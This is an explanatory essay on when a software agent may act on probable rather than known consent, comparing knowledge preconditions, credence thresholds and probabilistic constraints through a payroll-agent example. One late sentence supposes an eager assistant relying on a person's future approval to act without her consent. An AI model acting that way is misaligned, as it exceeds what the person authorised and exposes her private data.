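# Credence thresholds in place of knowledge: when may an AI agent act on probable consent?

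## What it means to require that an agent know consent was given

A software agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf, for example by sending messages, making bookings, deleting files or paying bills. Many of these actions are acceptable only if a particular person has agreed to them, so whoever writes the agent's specification (the statement of what it may and may not do) has to make consent a condition for acting. But the agent has access only to messages about consent, and these can be wrong. The specification can require the agent to know that the person agreed, or require only a high probability that they did. The tools for comparing these requirements come mostly from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and from the theory of distributed systems, where computer scientists have used a logic of knowledge since the 1980s to analyse machines that coordinate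 by exchanging messages.

Suppose an office agent looks after a company's payroll files, and a bank asks it for an employee's salary record while considering her mortgage application. The agent may send the record only if she consents. What counts as consent is a separate question, so this example assumes that she either has agreed or hasn't. Human employers already face a similar constraint. *Collecting and keeping employment records*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, advises them to avoid relying on a worker's consent unless they are confident they can show that the worker gave it freely.

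The specification can state the agent's rule in three ways. The plain rule allows the agent to send the record only if she has consented. A knowledge precondition allows the agent to send it only if the agent knows that she has consented. (Older work on planning, such as *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, uses the phrase for what an agent must know to be able to perform an act at all, for instance a recipe for it.) The third option uses the agent's credence, which is the probability it assigns to her having consented, given the information it has. A threshold rule allows the agent to send the record only if this credence is at least some fixed number t, say 0.99.

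### What "knows" means for a program

Under the standard definition, an agent knows something when it is true in every state of affairs compatible with the agent's information. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with someone who is walking through San Francisco on a sunny day and has heard nothing about the weather in London. It is sunny in San Francisco in every state compatible with his information, so he knows the weather there. He does not know the weather in London, because it is sunny there in some of those states and raining in others.

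To apply this to programs, Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, starts from the set of all histories that could unfold in a system, each of them complete and covering all the agents and their surroundings. A situation is one moment in one such history. In every situation each agent has a local state, which is everything it has available when it chooses what to do: its inputs, its memory, its records. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent then knows a fact φ in a situation s if φ holds in every situation of the system that the agent cannot distinguish from s. Writing ℓ(s) for the agent's local state in s, and K for "the agent knows that":

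$$K\varphi \text{ holds in } s \iff \varphi \text{ holds in every } s' \text{ with } \ell(s') = \ell(s).$$

This has nothing to do with thinking. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bed lamp. In the off position the switch "knows" that the lamp is dark. In the on position it knows that the lamp is shining only if the system contains no history in which the bulb has burnt out. Fagin and colleagues likewise treat knowledge as something that a designer ascribes to the agent from outside, with no assumption that the agent computes it or could answer questions about it. For the office agent to know that the employee consented is just for its inbox and files, being what they are, to exclude every situation in which she didn't. (A working agent also has to detect that it is in such a local state, which is a separate job for the engineers.)

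Knowledge in this sense is factive, meaning that an agent can know only what is true. This is because the actual situation is indistinguishable from itself, so φ must hold in it. High credence is not factive. An agent can assign a probability of 0.99 to something false, and a well-calibrated agent sometimes will.

Knowledge is also closed under conjunction: an agent that knows A and knows B knows "A and B". Suppose the salary file also lists the income of the employee's husband, so the company needs his consent too. If she has consented in every situation compatible with the agent's local state, and so has he, then both have consented in all of those situations, and the agent knows it. Fagin and colleagues prove the more general result that an agent which knows A and knows that A implies B also knows B. Credence is worse here too, since an agent can have a credence of 0.95 in each consent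 but less than 0.95 that both were given.

### Why the plain rule already demands knowledge

For an ordinary program, the plain rule is exactly as strict as the knowledge precondition, even though it doesn't refer to the agent's information and looks like the mildest of the three.

Moses gives the example of a bank that wants its cash machines to pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the rest of the bank and declines to pay her. The specification doesn't mention what the machine knows, but the machine is still right to refuse. If it paid Alice while disconnected, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it can't tell the two apart.

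Moses generalises this into the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a fact is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then the agent's knowing that fact is also a necessary condition for performing it. A fact counts as a necessary condition if it holds in every situation of the system in which the agent performs the action. The proof needs one assumption, which is that the agent's local state completely settles whether it acts. (Moses calls such actions "conscious", but the word carries no more weight than this.) A deterministic program that gets to move at every step satisfies the assumption, and *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the principle for deterministic protocols. For the salary record the proof goes like this:

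1. Suppose the agent sends the record in some situation s without knowing that the employee consented.
2. By the definition of knowledge, the system contains a situation s′ in which the agent has the same local state and she has not consented.
3. The local state settles whether the agent sends the record, so the agent sends it in s′ too.
4. In s′, then, the agent sends the record without consent, and consent was not a necessary condition for sending it after all.

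If consent must hold whenever the agent sends the record, the agent must know of the consent whenever it sends the record. The converse holds because knowledge is factive, meaning that the agent can know of the consent only if there is consent. The plain rule and the knowledge precondition therefore exclude the same designs. They can still differ on a single occasion, because an agent that sends the record on a hunch may happen to have the employee's consent, and then it does not break the plain rule on that occasion. But it would also have sent the record in a situation it could not tell from this one, where the employee had not consented, and that would have broken the rule.

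Language-model agents do not quite fit the assumption, because they usually pick their words partly at random and may act one time and hold back the next on identical inputs. A slightly different form of the argument still holds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that if everything an agent may look up returns the same results with the same probabilities in two worlds, the agent has the same probability in both of acting before it asks its first question. An office agent that sends the record in three out of ten cases with real consent will therefore send it in three out of ten matching cases without consent, and it can reduce the second figure to zero only by reducing the first to zero. If the two worlds produce slightly different transcripts, the probabilities of acting can differ by at most as much as the distributions of those transcripts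 do.

If an agent may act without knowing that consent was given, no design can guarantee that it never acts without consent. Whoever drops the knowledge precondition accepts that, in some situations the system allows, the agent will send a record without its owner's consent. The specification can only limit how often this happens.

Criminal law offers a human example of this choice. Moses observes that a legal system that must jail only the guilty needs judges who know that the defendant did it. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, read "beyond reasonable doubt" as a probabilistic standard, under which a judge may convict only if she believes very strongly in the defendant's guilt. Courts will occasionally convict an innocent person under this weaker standard, but they would hardly convict anyone if they required knowledge in the formal sense.

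### When no message is good enough

The office agent is in the same position as those courts because of how it hears about consent. Four situations could explain what is in its inbox.

| What happened | Has she consented? | Reply in the agent's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| She agrees and her reply arrives | Yes | "Yes" |
| She refuses and her reply arrives | No | "No" |
| She refuses and somebody sends a "yes" in her name | No | "Yes" |
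| She agrees to some other request and the mail system files her reply under this one | No | "Yes" |

If the system contains only the honest deliveries in the top two rows, an agent that finds a "yes" in its inbox knows that she consented and may send the record. If the system also contains the forged reply or the misfiled one, the agent no longer knows this, because it could find the same "yes" when she never consented.

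The agent can fail to know that the employee consented even if she typed the "yes" herself and the mail worked perfectly, because its inbox would have looked the same if someone else had typed it. Asking her to confirm doesn't help, since someone could forge the confirmation too. A digital signature on the reply makes forgery much harder, but someone else might have got hold of her key. If the system contains at least one situation in which someone else sent the message, for every message that could arrive, the agent never knows that she consented. An agent that honours the knowledge precondition therefore avoids unauthorized acts only by never sending the record, even when she has consented.

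Work on distributed systems contains a stronger version of this result. A Byzantine agent can depart from its program in any way, including by lying, forging messages, or having records of events that never happened. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual way to show that an agent does not know of an event, which is to remove the event from a history and check that the agent's local state stays the same. It then states a theorem for agents without a shared clock. If even one agent in the system may be Byzantine, an agent open to such faults can never know that an event in its records occurred, or that it is itself working correctly. The theorem relies on an altered history like the philosophers' brain in a vat, in which the agent is malfunctioning and everything in its log is fake. According to *A Logic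 for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024), the mere possibility of Byzantine agents deprives even correct agents of this knowledge, whether or not any faults occur.

Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, concludes that knowledge is "too strong" to trigger actions in systems whose agents may be faulty, and describes a replacement that doesn't use probabilities. The agent acts if it knows that a fact φ holds assuming the agent itself is working correctly, written K(correct → φ). A correct agent that acts on this is always right about φ. A faulty agent may be wrong, but it couldn't be relied on to follow its specification anyway. *Fire!* (2021) had already presented this weaker attitude, which it calls belief, as what agents are left with when they can rely on neither knowledge nor their own correctness.

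This only partly solves the problem with the salary record. It deals with the possibility that the agent's own log is corrupt, but not with the forged reply. In that situation the agent is working correctly and somebody else is lying, so "if the agent is working correctly, she consented" is false, and the agent cannot know it. Kuznets and colleagues note that this kind of belief can be mistaken because of the agent's own faults but not because others have misinformed it. An agent exposed to convincing liars will therefore not have the belief.

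A limit on the number of liars does help. If at most f of the agent's informants can be faulty, then a message from f + 1 different informants must be true, because at least one of them is honest. With f = 1, the office agent could rely on two colleagues' separate reports that the employee consented, provided that each had spoken to her and the agent's own records are sound. But "at most one informant is faulty" is an assumption about which situations can arise, and someone has to decide whether to make it.

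### Which situations the model includes

Whether an agent knows something can depend on which other histories the model includes, even when the actual events are the same. In an example of Moses's, a message from Alice reaches Bob one time step after she sends it. If the model also includes histories in which messages get lost, Alice doesn't know at that moment that hers has arrived. If messages arrive after exactly one step in every history, she does know. Fagin and colleagues remark in passing that the walker in their San Francisco example knows it is sunny only because they have left out the possibility that he is hallucinating, and they advise modellers to include everything relevant.

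*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) builds an account of knowledge on the same observation. On Lewis's definition, someone knows a thing if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". People know a great deal in daily life because they properly ignore possibilities such as conspiracies and hallucinogens in the tap water, but they lose that knowledge when a philosopher raises these possibilities and they no longer ignore them. Lewis's first limit on what anyone may ignore is that the possibility that actually obtains is never properly ignored.

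The formal definition needs the same caution when a designer applies it to a real office, because factivity guarantees truth only within the model. If the designer leaves out the possibility of forgery and somebody forges a reply, the model doesn't include the actual situation. The agent then counts as "knowing" that the employee consented, and it sends her salary record to the bank against her wishes.

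If the designer requires the agent to know that consent was given, and the model includes the possibility of forgery, the agent never acts. The designer can leave forgery out so that the agent acts, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption that nobody forges anything. The obvious reason for leaving a possibility out is that it is very unlikely, which is itself a judgement of probability that the designer makes once and in advance, without giving a number.

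A threshold rule states the required credence explicitly, so people can debate it. Suppose that in offices like this one, 998 of every thousand "yes" replies are genuine. An agent with no other evidence then has a credence of 0.998 that the employee consented. If t is 0.99, the agent sends the record to the bank. For every thousand such replies, it also sends the records of two people who never agreed.

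Zamir and Moses explicitly limit the Knowledge of Preconditions principle to deterministic actions whose preconditions must surely hold whenever the agent acts. Their own work addresses the case where the precondition need only hold with high probability. The same distinction applies to consent. The knowledge precondition requires that, for every local state in which the agent sends the record, the employee has consented in all situations compatible with that state. The threshold rule requires only that the compatible situations in which she has consented carry at least t of the probability. How does replacing knowledge with a credence of at least t change what the agent does and what the employee can count on?

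## How probabilistic epistemic logic expresses high credence

To compare a knowledge precondition with a threshold rule, a designer needs a language that can express both. Probabilistic epistemic logic can do this because it adds probabilities to the formal logic of knowledge. Its standard version comes from Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994). With this logic, a designer can write "send the record only if the probability of consent is at least 0.95", work out in which situations the rule lets the agent act, and prove what else follows.

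### Situations with weights

Fagin and Halpern keep the possible situations and the relation of indistinguishability that define knowledge, and they add a probability space for each agent in each situation. A probability space has a sample space (a set of situations), a collection of subsets that have a probability, and a measure μ that gives each of those subsets a number from 0 to 1. For a single agent, with μₛ as its measure in situation s and Sₛ as its sample space there:

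$$P(\varphi) \ge b \text{ holds in } s \iff \mu_s(\{s' \in S_s : \varphi \text{ holds in } s'\}) \ge b.$$

The agent's probability for φ is at least b if the weights of the situations in which φ is true add up to at least b. The language also allows weighted sums of probabilities. If c stands for "she has consented", then P(c) − 49·P(¬c) ≥ 0 means that consent is at least 49 times as probable as its absence. Formulas can also be nested, so K(P(c) ≥ 0.95) means that the agent knows its probability for consent is at least 0.95.

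*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) starts from the most general version of the logic, in which knowledge and probability are independent. An agent could then know that the employee consented and still give her consent a probability of 0.3, because its sample space may contain situations it has ruled out. The usual remedy is to include only situations that the agent considers possible in the sample space, so that everything the agent knows has probability 1. Linglib's *Knowledge-Probability Structures*, which formalises these models in the proof assistant Lean, has a condition of this kind, called CONS, and three further conditions.

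A credence is a probability given the agent's local state, which narrows things down further. van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, give the recipe. Start with one prior probability P over all situations, keep only those that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual situation s, and rescale so that their weights add up to 1. With [s] for the set of situations indistinguishable from s:

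$$P_s(\varphi) = \frac{P(\varphi \text{ and } [s])}{P([s])}.$$

Suppose that before any reply arrives the office agent gives the employee's consent a probability of 0.5. A "yes" reaches its inbox in 98% of the cases in which she has consented, and in 2% of those in which she hasn't, through forgery or misfiling. Consent together with a "yes" then has a prior weight of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and a "yes" without consent has a weight of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. An agent that finds a "yes" can discard everything else, so its credence in consent is

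$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.01} = 0.98.$$

The agent sends the record if t is 0.95 but not if t is 0.99. In both of the remaining situations, including the one in which she never consented, P(c) ≥ 0.95 is true and Kc is false. The agent's credence also depends heavily on the prior. If only one employee in five agrees to such requests, the two weights are 0.196 and 0.016, and the same "yes" raises the credence only to about 0.925.

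### Three readings of "high credence"

Someone who writes "the agent must be highly confident of consent" into a specification might mean any of these:

- P(c) ≥ t: the agent's probability for consent is at least t.
- K(P(c) ≥ t): the agent knows that this probability is at least t.
- P(c) = 1: the agent is certain.

P(c) ≥ t and K(P(c) ≥ t) are equivalent if the agent's local state fixes the probability, as it does in van Eijck and Renne's recipe. Suppose the agent's credence in c is at least t in situation s. In any situation s′ that the agent cannot tell from s, the same set of situations is compatible with its information, so its credence in c is the same. That credence is therefore at least t in every such s′, so the agent knows in s that P(c) ≥ t. Conversely, K(P(c) ≥ t) implies P(c) ≥ t because knowledge is factive.

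This makes the threshold rule easier to obey than the plain rule. Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle applies to both, so the plain rule requires the agent to know that there is consent, which is difficult. The threshold rule only requires it to know that its credence is at least t, which it does whenever its credence is that high.

The two conditions come apart when the probability depends on something the agent can't see. Suppose nobody has told a newly installed agent whether it works for an agreeable company, where half the employees consent to such requests, or a wary one, where a fifth do. A modeller may decline to put a probability on that question and give each company its own probability space. After a "yes", the probability of consent is 0.98 in the agreeable company and 0.925 in the wary one. If the agent is in fact in the agreeable company, P(c) ≥ 0.95 is true, but the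 agent doesn't know it. It knows only that the probability is at least 0.92. (Tomović and her co-authors illustrate the point with an agent that faces two scenarios, one giving an event a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/4, and so knows only that the probability is at least 1/4.)

A rule that requires P(c) ≥ 0.95 would make the agent send the record in one company and withhold it in the other, although its inbox is the same in both. No deterministic program can do that. A program can follow a rule that requires K(P(c) ≥ 0.95), and the agent then withholds the record in both companies. Alternatively, the modeller can give the two companies equal prior probability and merge the probability spaces. The credence after a "yes" is then 0.343/0.356, or about 0.963, and the agent sends the record in both. So with the same t and the same evidence, whether the agent acts depends on whether the modeller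 assigned probabilities to the two companies.

The lecture slides of Pacuit and Sack (2009), *Reasoning with Probabilities*, give a sharper example from Fagin and Halpern. One agent receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at it. A second agent sees neither the bit nor the result, and wonders whether they match (heads counts as 1). The bit has no given probability, since an opponent might have picked it. With a single sample space of all four combinations, heads has a probability of 1/2 but a match has no probability. With a separate space for each value of the bit, the probability of a match is 1/2 in both, and the second agent knows this. With a separate space for each of the four combinations, the probability of a match is 1 in two of them and 0 in the others, and the second agent does not know which applies. In that last model, P(match) ≥ 0.95 is true whenever the bit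 and coin match, although the second agent has learned nothing. The formula then does not express confidence in the usual sense, so a specification that uses P(c) ≥ t should also state which probability space it refers to.

An English sentence about probability can also leave unclear whether the believer has an exact value in mind. Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, considers "Ann believes that the probability of rain is at least 50%". The formula P(rain) ≥ 0.5 is true only if Ann assigns rain an exact probability of 0.5 or more. The English sentence usually means that she has ruled out values below 0.5 and has no exact value in mind. Guallart represents this with a belief function, which gives a lower bound on the probability and allows any value above it. An office agent has only a lower bound if its designers can say only that at least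 95% of "yes" replies are genuine. It can still follow a threshold rule if the rule compares the lower bound with t.

### Why probability 1 can still differ from knowledge

In a finite model that gives every situation positive probability, certainty (credence 1) is equivalent to knowledge. Any situation without consent that is compatible with the agent's local state has positive probability, so it keeps the agent's credence in consent below 1. Van Eijck and Renne build this equivalence into their definitions by letting K stand for probability 1. In such a model, a threshold of 1 amounts to requiring knowledge of consent, so the agent can never act if forgery is possible.

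The difference appears once some situations have probability 0. In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (2013) shows that when one probability function covers all situations, certainty follows the laws of KD45, a logic commonly used for belief, in which beliefs can be false. If every situation has positive probability, certainty follows the laws of S5, the standard logic of knowledge. Halpern also proves that the situations in which the agent is certain of something false have a total probability of 0.

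That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because it relies on probabilities the modeller chose. If the modeller includes forged replies but assigns them probability 0, the agent acts on a forged "yes" just as it would if the model left forgery out. The model also assigns probability 0 to the agent making this mistake.

Probability 0 can also arise without any mistake. Suppose that on each day the employee hasn't yet replied, she replies with probability 1/2. She stays silent for n days with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the probability that she never replies is 0, and the agent is certain that she will reply. But the history in which she never replies is still possible, so the agent doesn't know that she will reply. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) gives an example of this form. Its systems are finite Markov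 chains, which move from state to state with fixed probabilities, and each agent observes only part of the state.

They also show that probability 1 and knowledge coincide for facts that the history so far already settles, because every stretch of history up to the present has positive probability in their systems. This result covers "She has consented" but not "She will reply some day," which depends on the future.

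### Which laws survive

The table compares knowledge, defined by indistinguishability, with a credence of at least t, where t lies strictly between 1/2 and 1. The countermodels use t = 0.95. Except where the table mentions the two companies, the situations listed are all those compatible with the agent's local state, and the numbers are their weights.

| Law | Knowledge | Credence of at least t | Countermodel or reason |
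|---|---|---|---|
| Factivity: the fact is true | Holds | Fails | Weights 0.98 and 0.02, with A true only in the heavier situation. In the lighter one the credence in A is still 0.98, and A is false. |
| One-premise closure: if the agent knows that A implies B, whatever meets the standard for A meets it for B | Holds | Holds | Every situation with A is also one with B, so B has at least as much weight. |
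| Closure under conjunction | Holds | Fails | Weights 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. A is false only in the second situation, B only in the third. A and B have 0.97 each, "A and B" has 0.94. |
| Consistency: A and not-A never both meet the standard | Holds | Holds | The two probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 1/2. |
| Positive introspection: an agent that meets the standard knows that it does | Holds | Holds if the local state fixes the probability, otherwise fails | In the agreeable company the probability is 0.98, but the agent doesn't know that it is at least 0.95. |
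| Negative introspection: an agent that falls short knows that it does | Holds | Holds if the local state fixes the probability, otherwise fails | In the wary company the probability is 0.925, but the agent doesn't know that it is below 0.95. |

Most of these entries follow from theorems that van Eijck and Renne prove. Their countermodel for conjunction is a race between three equally good horses, with a threshold of 1/2. The agent is willing to bet against each horse, since each has a 2/3 probability of losing. It isn't willing to bet that horses 1 and 2 will both lose, because that requires horse 3 to win, which has a probability of only 1/3. Van Eijck and Renne see no paradox here, since a conjunction of independent and uncertain facts is always less probable than either fact alone.

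One-premise closure is useful when the agent knows that one claim implies another. For example, if it knows that the company's form lets people consent only after they have opened the bank's letter, its credence that the employee opened the letter is at least as high as its credence that she consented. This guarantee fails if the implication is only probable. In the three-situation model from the table, A and "if A, then B" each have a probability of 0.97, but B can be true only in the first situation, which gives it a probability of 0.94. The implication still holds in the second situation because A is false there.

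*A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) gives the exact limit on such losses. If the agent's probability for "A implies B" is at least α and its probability for A is at least β, its probability for B is at least α + β − 1. The probability that both premises hold is at least α + β − 1, because the probability that at least one holds cannot exceed 1. B is true whenever both hold, so its probability is at least as high. When α and β are both 0.97, the bound is 0.94, which the example just given attains. Thresholds therefore support inference from uncertain premises, but the guaranteed probability drops with each step, and an agent that chains many steps may end up with no guarantee.

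Wang's logic refines consistency in a similar way. If A has a probability of at least α, not-A cannot have a probability of at least β whenever α + β is greater than 1. The law in the table fails when t is exactly 1/2, because heads and tails on a fair coin each have a probability of 0.5 and both meet the threshold. Van Eijck and Renne avoid this by requiring a probability strictly greater than their threshold. Otherwise, the choice between "at least" and "more than" matters only when an agent's credence is exactly t, where it can determine whether the agent may act.

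Wang's models also allow the agent's probability measure to change arbitrarily from one situation to the next, so introspection is not generally valid in them. It is valid for an office agent with one prior and a definite local state. All of these laws describe the credence that a designer ascribes to the agent from outside. A program that prints its own probability estimates may violate any of them, including consistency.

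### Bets and values

van Eijck and Renne write Bφ, "the agent believes φ", for a probability greater than a fixed number, and explain the definition with a bet. Let the threshold be the fraction p/q. An agent stakes p dollars on φ and gets q dollars back if φ is true. Its expected gain is q·P(φ) − p, which is positive exactly if P(φ) is greater than p/q. Hence their motto, "belief is willingness to bet". At a threshold of 0.95 the agent pays 95 dollars for a ticket that is worth 100 if the employee has consented. With a credence of 0.98 it expects to gain 3 dollars. The analogy is imperfect for the salary record, since the agent would be placing a bet that the employee pays for if it loses.

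A logic that contains only K and B, with no numbers in its formulas, is hard to axiomatize completely. van Eijck and Renne give a complete set of axioms for a threshold of 1/2, meaning that every law valid at that threshold follows from the axioms, and credit the original result to the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen. They left the question open for every higher threshold. A credence of 0.51 is too low to let an agent disclose salaries, so the thresholds that matter for consent are among those their axioms don't cover. Fagin and Halpern's language avoids this problem because its formulas can include arithmetic with probabilities. Its axioms combine the laws of S5 with the additivity of probability and the rules for linear inequalities, and they are complete for all thresholds.

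Wang's logic extends the idea of a threshold from facts to values. Sometimes the agent has to settle which of several answers is right, such as which bank the employee meant by "send it to my bank". Wang counts an agent as knowing the value of a term if exactly one candidate has a probability of at least η, where η must be greater than 1/2. Two candidates can't both reach such a threshold. Wang's example is an attacker who infers somebody's disease or income bracket from other data. If the candidates have probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, the attacker counts as knowing the value at any η up to 0.62, but if the probabilities are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, the attacker doesn't know the value because none of them exceeds 1/2.

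The logic therefore has separate thresholds for facts, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and for values, which must exceed 1/2. Despite the name, this kind of "knowing" isn't factive, so the attacker may settle on the wrong value, and an office agent may send the record to the wrong bank.

### What a machine can check

If the model is finite and describes a single moment, a computer can check a threshold rule with basic arithmetic. For each local state, it adds the weights of the compatible situations in which there is consent, divides by the total weight of all compatible situations, and compares the result with t.

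It is harder to determine whether a formula is true in at least one model, which is how a designer would check whether two requirements contradict each other. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo proved in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988) that this problem is NP-complete for the logic of probability without knowledge. The corresponding problem for ordinary propositional logic is in the same class, so including probabilities adds surprisingly little difficulty. In richer languages, where formulas can quantify over individuals ("every employee") and refer to what is common knowledge in a group, no algorithm can even list all the valid formulas. Tomović and her co-authors obtain a complete system for such a language only by allowing proofs with infinitely many steps.

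Threshold rules cause the most trouble when credence changes over time. Before installing the office agent, a designer would want to know whether any sequence of messages could raise its credence in consent above t. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that no algorithm can answer this question for every finite Markov chain if the agent remembers everything it has observed. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a string of letters, change state at random after each letter, and accept the string if the probability of ending in a favourable state exceeds a fixed number. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts any string. For each automaton, van der Meyden and Patra build a chain in which the agent's observations spell out a string and its credence afterwards equals the automaton's probability of ending in a favourable state.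 An algorithm that answered the designer's question for every chain could therefore also decide whether any given automaton accepts a string, which is impossible.

The corresponding question about knowledge is decidable, even for agents with perfect memory. For a single agent, this is because whether it knows that consent was given depends only on which states of the system are compatible with its observations, and a finite system has only finitely many sets of states. The agent's credence also depends on the probabilities of those states, which can take infinitely many combinations of values as messages accumulate. A designer can therefore verify a knowledge precondition automatically over an unlimited future, which is a practical advantage over a credence threshold.

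The problem is more tractable, but still hard, when the agent has less memory. Van der Meyden and Patra also consider agents that have access only to the current time and their current observation. For these agents, an algorithm that could tell, for every threshold, whether the credence ever equals it would solve the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. When they wrote, that problem had been open since the 1930s. An earlier procedure for a related logic handles all thresholds outside an exceptional set, which can be as small as one likes. The difficult cases arise when the probability converges towards the threshold.

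These results rule out a general method, but a particular agent may still be easy to analyse. Suppose t = 0.99 and the office agent asks for confirmation. If errors in the two replies are independent, a second "yes" multiplies the odds of consent by 49 again, from 49 to 1 up to 2401 to 1, and the credence rises to about 0.9996. If whoever forged the first reply would always forge the next one too, and a genuine "yes" is always followed by another, the credence stays at 0.98 however often the agent asks, so the agent never sends the record. A designer can also limit the exchange to, say, 20 messages, each from a fixed list. The number of possible sequences is then finite, and a program can in principle compute the credence after each one.

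## What a credence threshold guarantees and how high to set it

The threshold rule has a precedent in *Probabilistic Agent Programs* by Dix, Nanni and Subrahmanian (2008), which goes back to work from 1999. They wanted to program agents that are unsure about the state of the world, such as a surveillance agent whose image recognition gives a vehicle a probability of 0.5 of being a T-72 tank and 0.4 of being a T-80. Every action has preconditions, and by default the agent may perform the action only if these have a probability of 1. Dix and colleagues then relax this requirement to a probability of at least p, for some chosen p.

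Lowering p can do more than give the agent permission. In one of their examples, a program's only rule is to perform a certain action, whose precondition has a probability of 0.7. If p is 0.8, the agent complies by doing nothing. If p is 0.6, it has to act. An office agent with orders to answer every request it may answer would likewise have to send more salary records if its designer lowered the threshold. (The relaxed version can also be much slower to run. With p below 1, the straightforward way of checking that an action leaves the agent's data consistent takes exponential time.)

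Some newer programming languages include such a test as a basic instruction. In pBLIMP, the language described in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025), a program can take one branch if the probability of a condition lies in a given interval and another if it doesn't. Enforcing a threshold is therefore fairly easy, but it is harder to say what a threshold of 0.99 achieves and why to choose it over 0.9 or 0.9999.

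### Credence at each act and the share of authorized acts

The threshold rule restricts the agent's credence every time it acts. A company may care more about how the acts turn out, and want at least 99% of the records that the agent sends to have their owner's consent. Zamir and Moses call a requirement of this form a probabilistic constraint:

$$\Pr(\text{consent} \mid \text{the agent acts}) \ge p.$$

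An agent can satisfy the constraint without following the threshold rule. Zamir and Moses show this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who must "fire" together. Each message between them has a one in ten chance of being lost. When Alice gets the signal to start, she sends Bob two messages in the first round and fires in the third, whatever happens in between. Bob fires in the third round if at least one of her messages reached him. In the second round he sends her a "Yes" or "No" to tell her whether he will fire, which can also be lost. The specification requires that when Alice fires, both fire with a probability of at least 0.95.

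Both of Alice's messages go missing with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Bob joins her with a probability of 0.99 and the design meets the specification. Her credence when she fires depends on what she has heard:

| What Alice hears | Probability | Her credence that Bob fires |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In nine cases out of a thousand, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob won't. An office agent could likewise satisfy a 99% constraint and still send a record to the bank with the employee's "no" in its inbox, as long as it did so rarely enough. The constraint protects the employees as a group but does nothing for the one who said no. This matters if people have a right against being exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right against the harm itself. Smith (2024) reports in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against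 Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept such a right. It would belong to each employee, so a good average over her colleagues wouldn't satisfy it, though a threshold applied to each act would come closer.

### How credence and outcomes are connected

The average of Alice's credences, weighted by how often she has them, is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99. This is exactly the probability that Bob joins her. Zamir and Moses's main theorem is that the two numbers agree in general, under a condition explained below:

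$$\Pr(\text{consent} \mid \text{the agent acts}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{credence in consent} \mid \text{the agent acts}].$$

This result is presented as the probabilistic counterpart of the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. The proof groups the agent's acts by the local state in which the agent performs them. Within each local state, the share of acts with consent equals the agent's credence there, so the overall share is the average of the credences.

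An agent that follows the threshold rule therefore also satisfies the matching constraint. If its credence is at least 0.99 whenever it acts, then its average credence when acting is at least 0.99, and so is the share of its acts that have consent. By the same theorem, the agent can raise this share by not acting when its credence is low. If Alice holds back after a "No", she fires in 0.991 of the cases and Bob fires with her in 0.99, so the probability that Bob fires when she does rises from 0.99 to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.99899. She loses no joint firings, because Bob would not have fired in the cases she gives up.

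The condition, which Zamir and Moses call local-state independence, is that in any given local state, whether the agent acts is independent of whether the fact is true. A deterministic agent always satisfies it, because its local state determines whether it acts, but an agent that makes random choices may not. In their counterexample, an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to perform an action, and the fact in question is that it does not perform this action. Just before the toss, its credence in that fact is 1/2, which meets a threshold of 1/2. But the fact is false whenever the agent performs the action, so the share is 0.

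That fact is contrived, but Zamir and Moses note that the same failure can occur when the action is sending a message and the fact is about what the recipient does later. Suppose the employee will sign a consent form this evening unless the agent has already sent her record, in which case she will be angry and refuse. The agent sends it at random in 1% of cases. Before it chooses, its credence that she will sign is 0.99, yet she never signs when it sends the record.

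A fact that the past has already settled satisfies the condition even if the agent acts at random. "She has consented" is such a fact, so the theorem applies to language-model agents too. It may not apply to "she will approve when she hears about it", which an eager assistant might be tempted to rely on.

Inferring credence from outcomes is less straightforward. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 employees consent and the agent sends all 100 records. One of the consenting employees confirms in person, so the agent is certain about her. Its credence for each of the others is 98/99, or about 0.9899. Exactly 99% of the records go out with consent, but in 99% of its acts the agent is just below a threshold of 0.99. Zamir and Moses use a construction like this to prove that an agent can satisfy a probabilistic constraint while its credence reaches p in an arbitrarily small fraction of its acts.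 (It must reach p at least sometimes, or the average would be too low.)

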